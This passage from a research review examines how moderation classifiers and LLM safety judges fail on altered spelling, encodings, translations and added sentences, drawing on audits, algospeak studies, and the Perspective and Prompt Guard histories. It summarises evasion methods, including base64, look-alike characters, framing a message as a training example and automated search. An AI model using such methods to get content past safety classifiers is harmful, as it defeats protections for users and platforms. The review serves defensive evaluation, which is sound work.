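Steger and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the fragments. An existing method, StochasTok, picks a token at random, splits it into two smaller vocabulary entries and repeats this a set number of times. It cannot produce every segmentation, because each intermediate piece must also be in the vocabulary. In the toy vocabulary of the theory section, it can split "refund" into re-fund but not into re-fu-n-d, because neither "fun" nor "nd" is an entry. It therefore misses the segmentation most like re-fu-m-d, which the misspelling "refumd"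 produced. The researchers' own method, Uniform-K, chooses with equal probability among all segmentations that have a given number of extra splits, so it can produce re-fu-n-d.

They fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words, then tested it on both normal and random segmentations. The amount of splitting is the number of extra splits divided by the number of tokens, so 0.1 means one extra split per ten tokens.

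| Segmentation in training | Accuracy, normal test text (%) | Accuracy, randomly segmented (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 94.0 | 64.2 |
| StochasTok, 0.1 | 94.8 | 83.1 |
| StochasTok, 1 | 95.0 | 94.7 |
| Uniform-K, 0.1 | 93.8 | 89.0 |
| Uniform-K, 1 | 94.8 | 97.6 |
| Any segmentation, equal probability | 92.8 | 98.8 |

One extra split per token removed nearly all of the loss and did not reduce accuracy on normal text. Training with the most randomness lowered that accuracy by 1.2 points. None of these methods slows the model in use, because it still receives the normal segmentation of each message. Training takes more computation if each example appears in several versions, and the researchers used ten per example.

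They also tried an approach that needs no training. They put ten solved examples in random segmentations before the question and gave the prompt to a larger Llama model. With StochasTok, accuracy on randomly segmented questions about letters rose from 70.3% to 81.8%. The gains on general knowledge and reasoning questions were smaller, and fully random examples lowered accuracy on a set of common-sense questions in normal segmentation from 68.3% to 62.3%.

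The tests used question answering and correctly spelt text, so they do not show that random segmentation helps a safety classifier with misspellings. A model trained to recognize "refund" from re-fu-n-d may handle re-fu-m-d more easily, but it still has to learn to ignore the m. A byte-level tokenizer, as in Perspective's later model, does not depend on word fragments, but the misspelling still changes the model's input.

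### Large models as judges

A provider can also replace the classifier with a more capable model. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five large language models with Jev, a commercial judge from TypeSafe AI. Jev returns a probability for each answer to questions the customer has set, and writes no text. The paper's authors list affiliations with Nankai University and Zhongguancun Laboratory, and none with a company whose product they tested, whereas Billennium's staff were evaluating their own classifier.

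The six judges received the same 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. A request counts as flagged if the judge does anything other than let it pass, including sending it to a human reviewer. To measure how stable the judges were, the researchers sent unaltered requests again and counted the decisions that changed.

| Judge | Harmful requests flagged (%) | Harmless requests flagged (%) | Median delay (seconds) | Decisions changed on repeat (%) |
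|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79 | 27 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 15 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81 | 17 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 88 | 12 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81 | 9 | 8.7 | 4.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 89 | 12 | 23.9 | 8.6 |

The harmless requests were designed to resemble the harmful ones, so the false positive rates would probably be lower on everyday traffic. The researchers reached the language models through a commercial relay service, which may explain some of the models' delay.

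In the language-and-encoding test, Li and colleagues altered each request in five ways and counted how many of the requests that each judge had originally flagged now passed. The six judges missed between 8% and 14% after translation into Chinese, which changes the words as well as their surface form, and the differences among the judges were too small to be reliable. Jev missed 9% (7 of 79) with digits in place of letters and 10% (8 of 79) in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. It was the only judge to miss none of the requests with Cyrillic look-alikes. Neither kind of judge was more robust across the whole test.

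Small differences between the language models mean little here. If a judge changes 5% to 9% of its decisions when it receives the same request twice, an alteration that lets through 5% may have had no effect. The 9% that got past Jev is better evidence of a real weakness, because Jev changed only 1% of its decisions on repetition.

In an early version of the Chinese test, Jev appeared far more robust than the language models, missing 8% compared with their 23% to 38%. This result was misleading because the model that produced the translations had refused 43% of the requests. The gap disappeared once every request had a translation. Anyone who uses a language model to prepare altered harmful texts should check the output for refusals.

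This trial cannot show whether large models catch disguised requests that small guard models miss, because the moderation test left out Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. Both return a single label, and the test required answers to a set of questions. In a separate test on phishing e-mails, Llama Guard 3 caught 52% before any alteration, while the six judges caught between 61% and 81%. Adding one sentence that presented the e-mail as a training example made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of those it had caught. On another task, the same sentence made Prompt Guard 2 flag more texts. Both results concern wording, not spelling, but they show that the same change can affect two small guards in opposite ways.

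A larger model is not always safer: GPT-4.1 handled altered Polish less well than the small HerBERT classifier did. Adding a warning to the prompt improved models' performance on altered Chinese only slightly.

Jev's published price is $0.042 per million input tokens, and Li and colleagues call it the cheapest of the six. At that price, a million messages of 200 tokens each would cost $8.40, plus the cost of the questions sent with them. At a false positive rate of 27%, human review of the wrongly flagged messages could easily cost more than that.

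### Combining defences

Suppose two classifiers each miss 40% of altered messages, and the system flags a message if either one flags it. The system misses 16% if their mistakes are independent, but still 40% if they miss the same messages. Two models with the same tokenizer and similar training data are likely to share many mistakes, so a provider has to measure the combined miss rate directly.

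Combining defences can also increase false positives. For example, a system could score both the original text and a normalized copy, and flag the message if either score is too high. If each version produced the 9,996 false alarms from the first section's example, the total would be between 9,996 and 19,992, depending on how many messages were falsely flagged in both versions.

Keeping the original text also preserves the disguise, which Graham's filter could use as evidence of spam. The system could pass on how many characters normalization changed as a separate signal, as long as it does not treat every Persian joiner as suspicious.

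To limit the delay, a provider can send only some messages to a slow judge. If a first judge takes 0.7 seconds and passes 5% of messages to a slower one that takes 4.6 seconds, the average delay is 0.93 seconds, although those 5% wait 5.3 seconds. If the first judge passes on only messages with borderline scores, a disguised message with a very low score, such as "refumd" in the toy filter, never reaches the slower judge. It would be better to pass on messages that contain mixed alphabets, hidden characters or long runs of single letters.

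Li and colleagues have some evidence that human review can serve as a further layer of defence. Adding one sentence led to more lenient decisions from Jev on 19 of its 79 flagged requests, and seven passed. Jev's confidence was low in all seven cases, so a rule that sends uncertain decisions to a reviewer would have caught them. They did not report a similar analysis for altered spelling. They also propose having a language model check Jev's uncertain decisions on less severe requests to reduce false positives, but they have not tested this.

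### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Almost all the gains described so far come from tests on fixed alterations, which the tester chose without regard to how the defence responded. *Baszta* acknowledges this weakness in its own trial. The canonicalizer reversed alterations that the developers had generated, and the classifier had already trained on three of the six. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the defence would work against someone who looks for an alteration that the rules do not cover.

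Steger and colleagues tested both random segmentations and segmentations found by a search program. The program tried many small changes to the token boundaries, kept the one that most favoured a wrong answer, and repeated the process from there. The normally trained model answered 64.2% of questions correctly under random segmentation, but only 6.1% under the search. Training with Uniform-K removed the loss of accuracy on random segmentations, but the search still reduced accuracy to 69.6%. The training helped greatly, but a provider that tested only random segmentations would have considered the problem solved. The search requires control over the token boundaries and access to the model's probabilities, so users of an ordinary comment form could not run it.

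An attacker with limited access can still search for wording that gets past a judge. Li and colleagues took 50 requests that each judge had blocked and let a program add sentences from a list of nine, with at most eight attempts per request. The program got five requests past Jev and eleven past GPT-6 Astra. When it received only the judge's decision, without probabilities, it got four past Jev and fourteen past GPT-6 Astra. Hiding the probabilities therefore gave little protection, although successful searches against Jev took a median of six attempts when they were hidden and four when they were shown. A judge that is fast and cheap for the provider to run is also fast and cheap for an attacker to probe. The search against Jev took about 200 seconds and cost $0.05 for all 50 requests, while the one against GPT-6 Astra took about 1,600 seconds.

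A defence isn't necessarily strong because a search finds few ways past it. In the fixed test, one sentence on the list, used alone, got 56% of the blocked requests past GPT-6 Astra, compared with 22% for the search. The search covered only the 50 requests closest to the threshold, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a better search would have found more. Most of the sentences on the list also came from attacks that already worked on language models, which probably made Jev look stronger by comparison.

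A more demanding test of a spelling defence would let a tester who knew its rules devise new alterations after the developers had finished the defence. The tester would record how many messages got through after one, ten and a hundred attempts, and have readers confirm that each successful version was still understandable. The tester would also run harmless messages through the defence at the same threshold.

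## Audits and field studies of deployed systems

Audits and field studies come closer to everyday use than controlled tests, which can't show how many people send altered text. Auditors run texts from existing collections through a commercial service and examine its mistakes. Field researchers collect what people post, or ask them why they write it that way.

### What five commercial services missed

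*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann et al., 2025) audited Amazon Comprehend, Google Natural Language, Microsoft Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective, using about five million queries sent between March and August 2024. The texts came from four English datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples. The hate speech is mostly explicit in Civil Comments and HateXplain, and mostly implicit in ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus. The services missed between 33% and 75% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, compared with 4% to 21% of those in HateXplain.

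To explain the misses, the auditors sampled some from ToxiGen and HateXplain and applied SHAP, a method that hides parts of a text in different combinations and estimates from the resulting scores how much each part raised or lowered the original score. Two of the auditors then read the texts alongside these estimates and assigned a reason to each of 1,086 misses.

| Reason for the miss (% of coded texts) | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
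|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate | 23 | 19 | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Descriptive statement | 21 | 15 | 19 | 22 | 20 |
| Group named indirectly | 15 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Positive words | 4 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Negation | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Counter-speech (replies that oppose hate) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Spelling variation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Coder unsure | 13 | 18 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Coder found no hate | 12 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 11 |
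| Number of texts coded | 226 | 312 | 220 | 181 | 147 |

Spelling variation explained 0% to 3% of each service's misses, or about 15 texts in total, while implicit hate explained 19% to 28%, or about 250 texts.

The coding is less exact than it looks in the table. In about a quarter of the texts, the coder was unsure or disagreed that the text was hateful, and the percentages for each service add up to only 87% to 95%. Perspective had the highest miss rate on both datasets but the fewest coded misses, so the auditors probably did not draw the same share from every service. Totals across services are therefore rough. The small share for spelling is more trustworthy because it is small in all five columns.

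The row for groups named indirectly includes invented names that the services did not recognise. People use invented names and respelled words for much the same purpose, so some of these texts might have counted as disguise under a different set of codes.

Three of the five providers gave no date for the model behind the service, so outsiders can't tell whether the results still apply to the current version. The auditors repeated their first two experiments after about three months and got consistent results, but that was in 2024.

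### Why the audit does not contradict the controlled tests

Texts with altered spelling can account for few of a classifier's misses, even if it misses many of them, when such texts are rare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 hateful texts, 100 of them with altered spelling. The classifier misses 20% of the 9,900 ordinary texts, which is 1,980, and 40% of the altered ones, which is 40. Altered texts then account for only about 2% of the misses. The controlled tests measured something like the miss rate on altered texts (40% here), while the audit measured something like their share of all misses (2% here).

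The audit's figure also depends on how much disguised text the datasets contain. Nobody wrote those texts to get past these five services. ToxiGen is partly machine-written, and language models usually spell correctly unless someone asks them not to. Messages that senders had rewritten after a filter blocked them would probably contain far more altered spelling.

The senders in a fixed dataset also cannot respond to the classifier. Someone who wants to get a message through will look for any alteration that works, even if it is rare in other people's messages. If many senders learned of it, it could quickly become a common cause of misses without any change in the classifier.

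### What blocked users did next on Roblox

Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, observed people responding to a filter in this way. Roblox is a gaming platform with many users under 18. Its chat filter replaces blocked text with hash signs, so users can see at once which part of a message it blocked. The researchers had no direct access to the chat text, so they recorded the chat window in four popular games and transcribed it with text-recognition software. They collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked some or all of the text in 4.3% of the messages.

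They then read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose earlier messages the filter had masked. These users respelled words, replaced letters with digits or symbols, switched to code words, rephrased sentences, and tried one version after another. Most often they spread a message over several lines. None of the controlled tests above covers split messages, because each test gives the classifier a whole text. A filter that scores each line separately may receive only fragments that look harmless, and correcting their spelling would not help.

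In the wider collection, the researchers found that the filter caught isolated explicit words but missed harm that developed over a conversation. Altered spelling was therefore only part of the problem, as in the audit, where most of the missed text had ordinary spelling.

The study shows which techniques people use, but not how many people use them, because the researchers chose users with at least seven masked messages and stopped reading when further users revealed no new techniques. Their data cleaning may also have removed some evidence, because they treated messages that were more than 85% similar as duplicates. If a user sent a long message twice and changed one letter the second time, the researchers could have kept only one version.

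### How common respelling is

Many people now alter words because they believe an algorithm will remove or hide posts containing the usual ones, a practice known as algospeak. It includes both altered spelling and substitute words, such as "unalived" for "killed". The controlled tests did not include substitute words.

*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) provides the largest count. It covers 200,913 Chinese videos that retell films, from 96 YouTube channels, at least 73 of which also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Creators often leave the narration unchanged and alter only the captions, for instance by replacing a Chinese character with Latin letters that indicate its sound. Zhao extracted the captions, had a language model suggest altered words, and checked the suggestions by hand. He then used the resulting dictionary of 2,067 altered terms to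 search all the videos.

| Unit | Share with altered words (%) |
|---|---|
| Channels with at least one altered word | 79.8 |
| Videos with at least one altered word | 15.1 |
| Occurrences of the dictionary's words | 2.7 |

The 2.7% comes from adding up Zhao's counts for 15 topics, which give 89,765 altered occurrences out of about 3.3 million. All three figures describe the same videos. A channel counted as using algospeak if even one word in one of its videos was altered, and channels averaged about 2,100 videos each in the collection. The 2.7% is the most useful of the three figures for a classifier that scores short texts, while the 79.8% shows how widely creators know the practice.

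Zhao's counts are too low because they include only replacements with Latin letters, not emojis, split characters or substitute words. But he studied film summaries, which contain a lot of violence and crime, partly because he expected more algospeak there than in videos about pets or education. The rate for all Chinese videos could therefore be higher or lower than the one he found.

*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 186,727 videos from Douyin and its rival Kwai and classified 6.11% as potentially harmful to teenagers. About 11% of those used coded terms, which mostly involved vocabulary rather than spelling. These figures are uncertain because the classifier wrongly flagged 3.43% of harmless videos in testing. At that rate, about 6,000 of the roughly 11,400 videos classified as harmful could be false alarms, unless someone checked the results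 afterwards.

*MTTM* (2023) reports which alterations real users had made in a collection of toxic posts. Sound-alike substitutions made up 36.4% of the alterations and split words 6.6%. Unicode normalization repairs neither. The percentages cover only altered posts, so they don't show what share of all toxic posts is altered.

### Why people alter harmless words

An altered word counts as evasion only if it also brings a classifier's score below the threshold. Zhao could see the changed spellings and reasonably assume that viewers still understood them, since creators want viewers to follow the story, but he had no access to the scores. His 2.7% therefore includes many words that no classifier would have flagged even with their normal spelling.

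Some of the altered words are harmless. Creators altered superlatives and words such as "first" 10,082 times. Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", and platforms enforce this rule against merchants. But creators also altered these words when only describing a film. A vice president of Douyin said that the restriction applies only to e-commerce and that many lists of supposedly sensitive words are rumours.

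Users were not convinced. China Media Project quotes one who replied that people can say whatever they like on Douyin, but that certain words reduce the number of views. The two sides may be talking about different things, since a platform can leave a post online and still recommend it to fewer people. A creator whose video does badly can't easily tell whether the cause was a word, the topic or the video itself. On Roblox, the hash signs at least show users what the filter blocked.

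Without such feedback, creators rely on one another and on commercial tools that check a text for risky words. Zhao ran two of these tools on the restored text of a 5% sample of captions. The tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, along with thousands that creators had left alone. Yet more than three quarters of the channels had altered words in most of the 15 topics, so creators seem to broadly agree on which subjects are risky, but not on which words. According to The Star's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), people act on such beliefs whether or not they are correct.

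Altered words also spread between platforms. Many of the channels had more followers on Douyin than on YouTube, and Zhao thinks their creators probably reused captions they had altered for Chinese platforms. A classifier on YouTube may therefore receive words that creators disguised for other platforms.

TikTok users who discuss sex, health or identity have given similar reasons for altering their language. For *How algorithm awareness impacts algospeak use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed creators who wanted to avoid unjust penalties and reduced reach when they posted about harmless subjects that the platform seemed not to want. *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* describes a sex educator who lost her TikTok account, so the fear has some basis. In the University of Illinois's *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*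 (2024), a researcher reports that users of all backgrounds alter their language, but that those who expressed the most fear came mainly from marginalised groups.

Interviews can explain a motive, but a survey gives a better idea of how many people share it. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) analyses answers from 627 people in the UK who had posted on TikTok. Of these, 12.8% reported that TikTok had removed something they posted, and 14.1% believed that it had limited the reach of a post. Disabled respondents reported both more often, even when the researchers accounted for whether they had posted on controversial subjects. But not all the differences between groups ran in the expected direction, and identity explained little of the variation in reported removals (an R² of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect prediction). The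 survey also has no independent check on whether the removed posts broke the rules.

### What stricter filtering costs legitimate speakers

Graham's spam filter could treat "tul1p" as strong evidence of spam because legitimate senders had no reason to write it. With algospeak, harmless posts use altered spellings too. If 200 harmful posts and 2,000 harmless ones used the same altered word, a classifier that flagged that spelling would catch all 200 harmful posts, but 91% of the posts it flagged would be harmless.

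Restoring the ordinary spelling before classification avoids this problem but can bring back false alarms on harmless posts that mention minorities. In one experiment, Hartmann and colleagues replaced terms for minorities with terms for the corresponding majority groups and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Sentences with terms in the "gay" subgroup scored 0.24 higher for hate on average than their majority versions, which is enough to lift a harmless sentence from 0.5 to above a threshold of 0.7. A person who respells such a word in a harmless post may be avoiding a false alarm, and a filter that undoes the respelling would restore that false alarm along with the correct detections. The experiment did not cover TikTok's own classifiers, so it makes TikTok users' suspicion more plausible but cannot confirm it.

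The auditors also coded 928 false alarms. Depending on the service, 6% to 27% were neutral sentences that merely named a group, 6% to 9% were replies that opposed hate speech, and up to 10% were slurs that members of a group had reclaimed. A lower threshold would probably add more false alarms of these kinds. On Civil Comments, Google's service missed only 1.8% of the hateful texts but flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones.

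A provider testing a new spelling defence should include real harmless posts with altered words, such as posts about sex education or health advice. Harmless sentences that a program has misspelled at random are a poor substitute, because they seldom contain the words that people feel a need to disguise.

### What only a platform's logs can show

A platform could measure successful evasion directly by drawing a random sample of posts, restoring the ordinary spelling by hand, and running the same classifier version on both forms. If a post scores above the threshold only in its restored form, the altered spelling let it evade the classifier. Reviewers would then sort these posts into harmful and harmless to find the rate of evasion and how many legitimate speakers avoided a false alarm.

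The sample would have to be large. If one post in 10,000 were a successful evasion, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten evasions, with a margin of error of roughly six in either direction. The staff could reduce the work by checking a larger share of the posts with mixed alphabets or unusual spellings, as long as they weighted the results to correct for this and also checked some ordinary-looking posts.

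Logs would also show how often a blocked user tries again with a different spelling and succeeds. To measure this, an analyst has to compare the blocked message with the one that passed. Roblox's filter receives both, but an outside observer sees only hash signs in place of the blocked message.

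## Two product histories: Perspective API and Prompt Guard

Outsiders rarely have access to a platform's logs, but some providers publish papers, notices and model cards, which are short documents describing a model's purpose, test results and limits. Perspective API and Meta's Prompt Guard both have several years of such documents, and the developers of both tried to fix a weakness to altered spelling or spacing. Perspective scores comments for toxicity, while Prompt Guard detects attempts to manipulate a language model, so their recall figures are not comparable. Readers can still compare what the two companies wrote about the weakness and the fix.

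### The first reports about Perspective

Jigsaw opened a public demonstration of Perspective on 23 February 2017. Four days later, researchers at the University of Washington reported that misspellings and unnecessary punctuation could get abusive comments past it.

According to Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017), Jigsaw replied that Perspective was at a very early stage and would detect only patterns similar to the toxic examples in its training data. Jigsaw invited users and researchers to submit corrections to improve the model. Its description of the problem was fair, but it applies to every classifier that learns from examples. The reply did not include a figure for how much recall customers would lose on misspelt comments. Corrections mainly help with spellings that somebody has already reported.

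In slides for Data Council, a data conference series, Jigsaw later credited the public demonstration with helping it find and fix problems. But people who want to evade the classifier can also use such a demonstration to test alterations.

AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* describes a later test in which a look-alike character still lowered a comment's score. The New York Times, a Perspective customer, had run a similar experiment and told its human moderators about the results. Customers that didn't run their own tests had to rely on outside reports.

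### How the byte-level model groups characters

The model that Lees and colleagues described in 2022 has no fixed vocabulary. It learns during training how to group bytes. For the word "refund", which has one byte per letter, it works as follows:

1. The model looks up a vector for each of the six bytes, then blends each vector with those of nearby bytes.
2. It divides the text into blocks in four ways, with one, two, three and four bytes per block. The two-byte blocks are "re", "fu" and "nd", and the three-byte blocks are "ref" and "und". The model combines the vectors in each block into one.
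3. A scoring function, which training adjusts along with the rest of the model, gives each block a number.
4. For each byte, the model takes the four blocks that contain it, one of each size, and converts their scores into weights that add up to 1.
5. It adds up the four block vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The result is a new vector for that byte.
6. It averages the new vectors in pairs, which halves the length of the sequence, and passes them to an ordinary transformer.

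In symbols, if $X_{b,i}$ is the vector of the block of size $b$ that contains byte $i$, and $p_{b,i}$ is that block's score, the new vector is

$$\hat{X}_i = \sum_{b=1}^{4} P_{b,i}\,X_{b,i}, \qquad P_{b,i} = \frac{e^{p_{b,i}}}{e^{p_{1,i}} + e^{p_{2,i}} + e^{p_{3,i}} + e^{p_{4,i}}}$$

The table follows the letter u in "refund" and in the misspelling "refumd". The scores are invented.

| Block size | Block in "refund" | Score | Weight | Block in "refumd" | Score | Weight |
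|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | 0 | 0.07 | u | 0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | fu | 1 | 0.20 | fu | 1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | und | 2 | 0.53 | umd | 0 | 0.13 |
| 4 | refu | 1 | 0.20 | refu | 1 | 0.37 |

In this example, the typo makes "umd" a less useful block than "und", so most of the weight moves to "fu" and "refu", which do not contain the error. The word's representation changes gradually, whereas in the earlier BPE example the same typo replaced one token with four.

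A real model may not behave this neatly. The blending in step 1 has already mixed some information about the m into the neighbouring vectors, and training is not guaranteed to give "umd" a low score.

Extra characters also cause difficulty because the blocks start at fixed intervals. A space after "re" shifts the rest of the text by one byte, so the two-byte blocks no longer include "fu" or "nd". A Cyrillic a does the same because it takes up two bytes instead of one. Lees and colleagues added the blending because the blocks do not overlap, and it should reduce the effect of such shifts without eliminating it.

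The grouping also saves computing time. A plain byte-level model is slow because a text has more bytes than tokens. The researchers measured 18.3 training steps per second for a plain model. Learned grouping raised this to 26.5, and removing the part of the network that generates text raised it to 32.9.

Doing without a vocabulary only slightly reduced the byte-level model's performance on ordinary English comments. Its AUC was 97.7%, compared with 97.4% for the existing Perspective service and 98.2% for a BERT model whose vocabulary Jigsaw had built from online comments.

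### The test with altered letters

Lees and colleagues tested the model on altered spelling using the English comments in Civil Comments. They listed readable substitutes for every letter, and for vowels the options included leaving the letter out. A program then replaced each letter with a given probability, from 0 to 50% in steps of ten points, and picked the substitute at random.

They ran four classifiers on these comments: the Perspective service of the time, BERT, Google's multilingual model mT5-small and the byte-level model with 102 million parameters. None had extra training on the altered comments. All four did about equally well on the original comments, and all got worse as the share of altered letters grew. The byte-level model declined least and did best at every level of alteration.

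The researchers then trained two of the models further on comments with 30% of their letters altered. The byte-level model recovered fully, to an AUC of 86.0%. The other, mT5-small, reached only 84.5%, which was 2.1 points below the 86.6% it had scored on unaltered comments before this training. That earlier score was slightly higher than the byte-level model's.

This is good evidence that the byte-level model handles altered text better, but weaker evidence that using bytes is the reason. Half of the model's first round of training drew on a collection of 4.6 billion comments and messages, which probably contained many misspellings, while mT5 was trained on web pages. The comparison with BERT is more informative because the BERT model was trained on the same collection and still did worse on altered text. But it also differed from the byte-level model in architecture and training method.

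Lees and colleagues intended the test to compare models under controlled conditions, not to represent realistic evasion. The program altered letters throughout a comment, whereas someone disguising an insult would alter the insult. The program also did not swap letters or insert spaces between them. A customer could not calculate recall at its own threshold from an AUC of 86.0%.

### A launch in ten languages

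On 9 December 2021, Jigsaw deployed a larger version of its byte-level model, with 268 million parameters, for ten languages: Arabic, simplified Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Polish and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in Latin letters. Lees and colleagues explain that no earlier candidate had been accurate, fair and fast enough for these languages.

English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish stayed on the older models, although an appendix to the paper lists Russian among the languages the new model served. Customers could get English scores from the new model only by requesting an experimental attribute.

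The published spelling test therefore did not cover what most customers received. Jigsaw tested the smaller model in English but launched the larger one in ten languages for which the paper has no comparable test. Requests for the standard English score still went to the older system, whose performance had fallen more than the byte-level model's in that test. Anyone who read the paper as a description of the English service would have overestimated its resistance to altered spelling.

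Jigsaw planned to move the remaining languages to the new model over time. Outsiders could not easily tell whether or when this happened, because the service returned scores without a version number.

### Scores that changed without notice

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the practical effect of this in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They took RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences that researchers use to test whether language models write toxic text. Its creators had split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation and scored both with Perspective before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%).

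Many of the changes were improvements. For example, the score for a prompt that began "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores for 232 prompts rose above 0.5. The ten largest increases included several prompts with a profanity inside a longer word or in a non-standard spelling, and the score for one of these rose from 0.21 to 0.91.

The ten prompts suggest that Perspective had learned some unusual spellings it used to miss. But with so few prompts, all chosen for their large score changes, they can't show that it had become better at altered spelling in general. The improvement may have come from the byte-level model or from newer training data, and the two sets of scores can't show which without version numbers.

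Published comparisons of language models also changed. HELM, a benchmark that ranks such models, was about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its results in April 2023. Of 37 models, 13 received a different toxicity figure, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place. Jigsaw had a mailing list for announcements but told users that it could not announce every update and that scores might change without notice.

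Unannounced changes also affect customers that act on the scores. In February 2021, Jigsaw reported that the gaming platform FACEIT used the scores to warn or ban players, who could appeal to a human moderator. If an update lowers the scores, a platform with a fixed threshold will issue fewer warnings even if players' messages stay the same.

The same problem makes a recorded weakness hard to use. For example, a customer who looked up Perspective's 2020 HateCheck results three years later could not know whether the results still applied to the model then in use.

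Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that providers number their model versions and announce updates consistently, and that benchmark operators regularly rescore a fixed set of texts. A customer could do the same with pairs of plain and altered texts. If the scores for both change, the model has changed more generally. If only the scores for the altered texts change, the update has probably affected how the model handles spelling. An update that changes neither may still affect scores for texts outside the set.

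### What closure does to a record of limits

Jigsaw's closure notice says that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a standalone tool like Perspective has fallen. Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another service. From January 2027, customers and researchers will no longer be able to run new text through Perspective.

This means that nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to verify or update any report about the classifier's weaknesses. If a researcher claimed in 2024 that a certain kind of misspelling lowered the scores, others won't be able to repeat the test, check the reported size of the effect, or find out whether an update fixed it. The old figures also don't carry over to a replacement service, since another model with different training data will have different weaknesses, which a customer that switches has to measure from the beginning.

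Hartmann and colleagues have preserved part of the record by submitting about 6.2 million texts from 77 datasets to Perspective between May and August 2026 and publishing scores for the 5.9 million that it scored successfully. Perspective provides no public version identifier, so they recorded the time of each request. These timestamps allow later readers to separate the scores from those of earlier years, though they do not identify the model that produced them.

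The archive includes all of HateCheck's sentences, so researchers will still be able to work out how many sentences in its five spelling tests Perspective caught in 2026 and compare the result with 2020. They will not be able to get scores for alterations that the 77 datasets lack. The archive also doesn't include the matched plain sentences missing from HateCheck, so anyone who wants scores for matched pairs has until the end of December to request them.

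Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the instructions it gave to annotators and the remaining data on scores. The models would be the most useful for studying altered spelling, because people could keep testing them.

### What Meta wrote about Prompt Guard

Meta released Prompt Guard in July 2024, along with its Llama 3.1 language models. Prompt Guard is a small classifier that screens text before a language model receives it. It looks for jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to override a model's safety features, and for injections, which are instructions planted in a web page or other outside text. Anyone who accepts the licence can download and run Prompt Guard, unlike Perspective.

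In the first Prompt Guard model card, for *Prompt-Guard-86M*, Meta warned that the classifier is "not immune to adaptive attacks", because attackers could use the published model to work out which texts would mislead it. The other limit Meta listed is that a prompt that is harmless in one application may be an attack in another. Meta still considered the classifier worthwhile because less motivated attackers tend to use common phrases that are easy to detect, and an attack would have to get past both Prompt Guard and the language model.

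The card also reports results on five test sets:

| Test set | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from the same sources as the training data | 99.9 | 0.4 |
| Injections from the same sources as the training data | 99.5 | 0.8 |
| English jailbreaks from a separate source | 97.5 | 3.9 |
| Machine-translated jailbreaks from that separate source | 91.5 | 5.3 |
| Injections from a separate security benchmark | 71.4 | 1.0 |

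Recall falls as the texts become less like the training data, which is useful for customers to know. But Meta reported no test set with altered spelling or spacing, so no measurement supports the warning about adaptive attacks.

### Version 2 and its new tokenizer

Meta published Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025. According to its model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, Meta added training data, changed the training objective and reduced version 1's three labels (benign, injection and jailbreak) to two. Meta also modified the tokenizer to resist inserted spaces and fragmented tokens, and released a smaller model with 22 million parameters.

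| Model | AUC, English (%) | Recall at 1% false positives, English (%) | Attacks prevented in AgentDojo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 98.7 | 21.2 | 67.6 |
| Version 2, 86 million parameters | 99.8 | 97.5 | 81.2 |
| Version 2, 22 million parameters | 99.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |

The first two columns come from a private benchmark that Meta built from datasets it had not used in training. The AgentDojo column comes from a public test of language models that carry out tasks with software tools. For this test, Meta compared the classifiers at settings that reduced the models' usefulness by 3%.

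Part of the rise in recall from 21.2% to 97.5% depends on the strict 1% limit on false positives. Version 1's AUC of 98.7% means that, on average, 1.3% of harmless prompts outscored an attack. At the 1% limit, version 1 missed 78.8% of attacks, and at least 1% of harmless prompts must have outscored each of those. That accounts for about 0.79 of the 1.3 percentage points. The remaining 0.51 points limit how far below the threshold the missed attacks could have ranked on average.

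Each attack that version 1 would still have missed at a 3% false positive rate uses up at least two more points, so it would have missed at most about a quarter of attacks (0.51 divided by 2). Version 1 would therefore have caught at least about three quarters of attacks if Meta had allowed 3% false positives. The strict limit is still a reasonable choice for a busy service, where most prompts are harmless.

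Both cards report 97.5% recall, but under different conditions. The first gives it for version 1 on one set of jailbreaks, at a false positive rate of 3.9%, and the second for version 2 on the private benchmark, at a false positive rate of 1%. A reader who compared only the recall figures could mistakenly conclude that nothing had improved.

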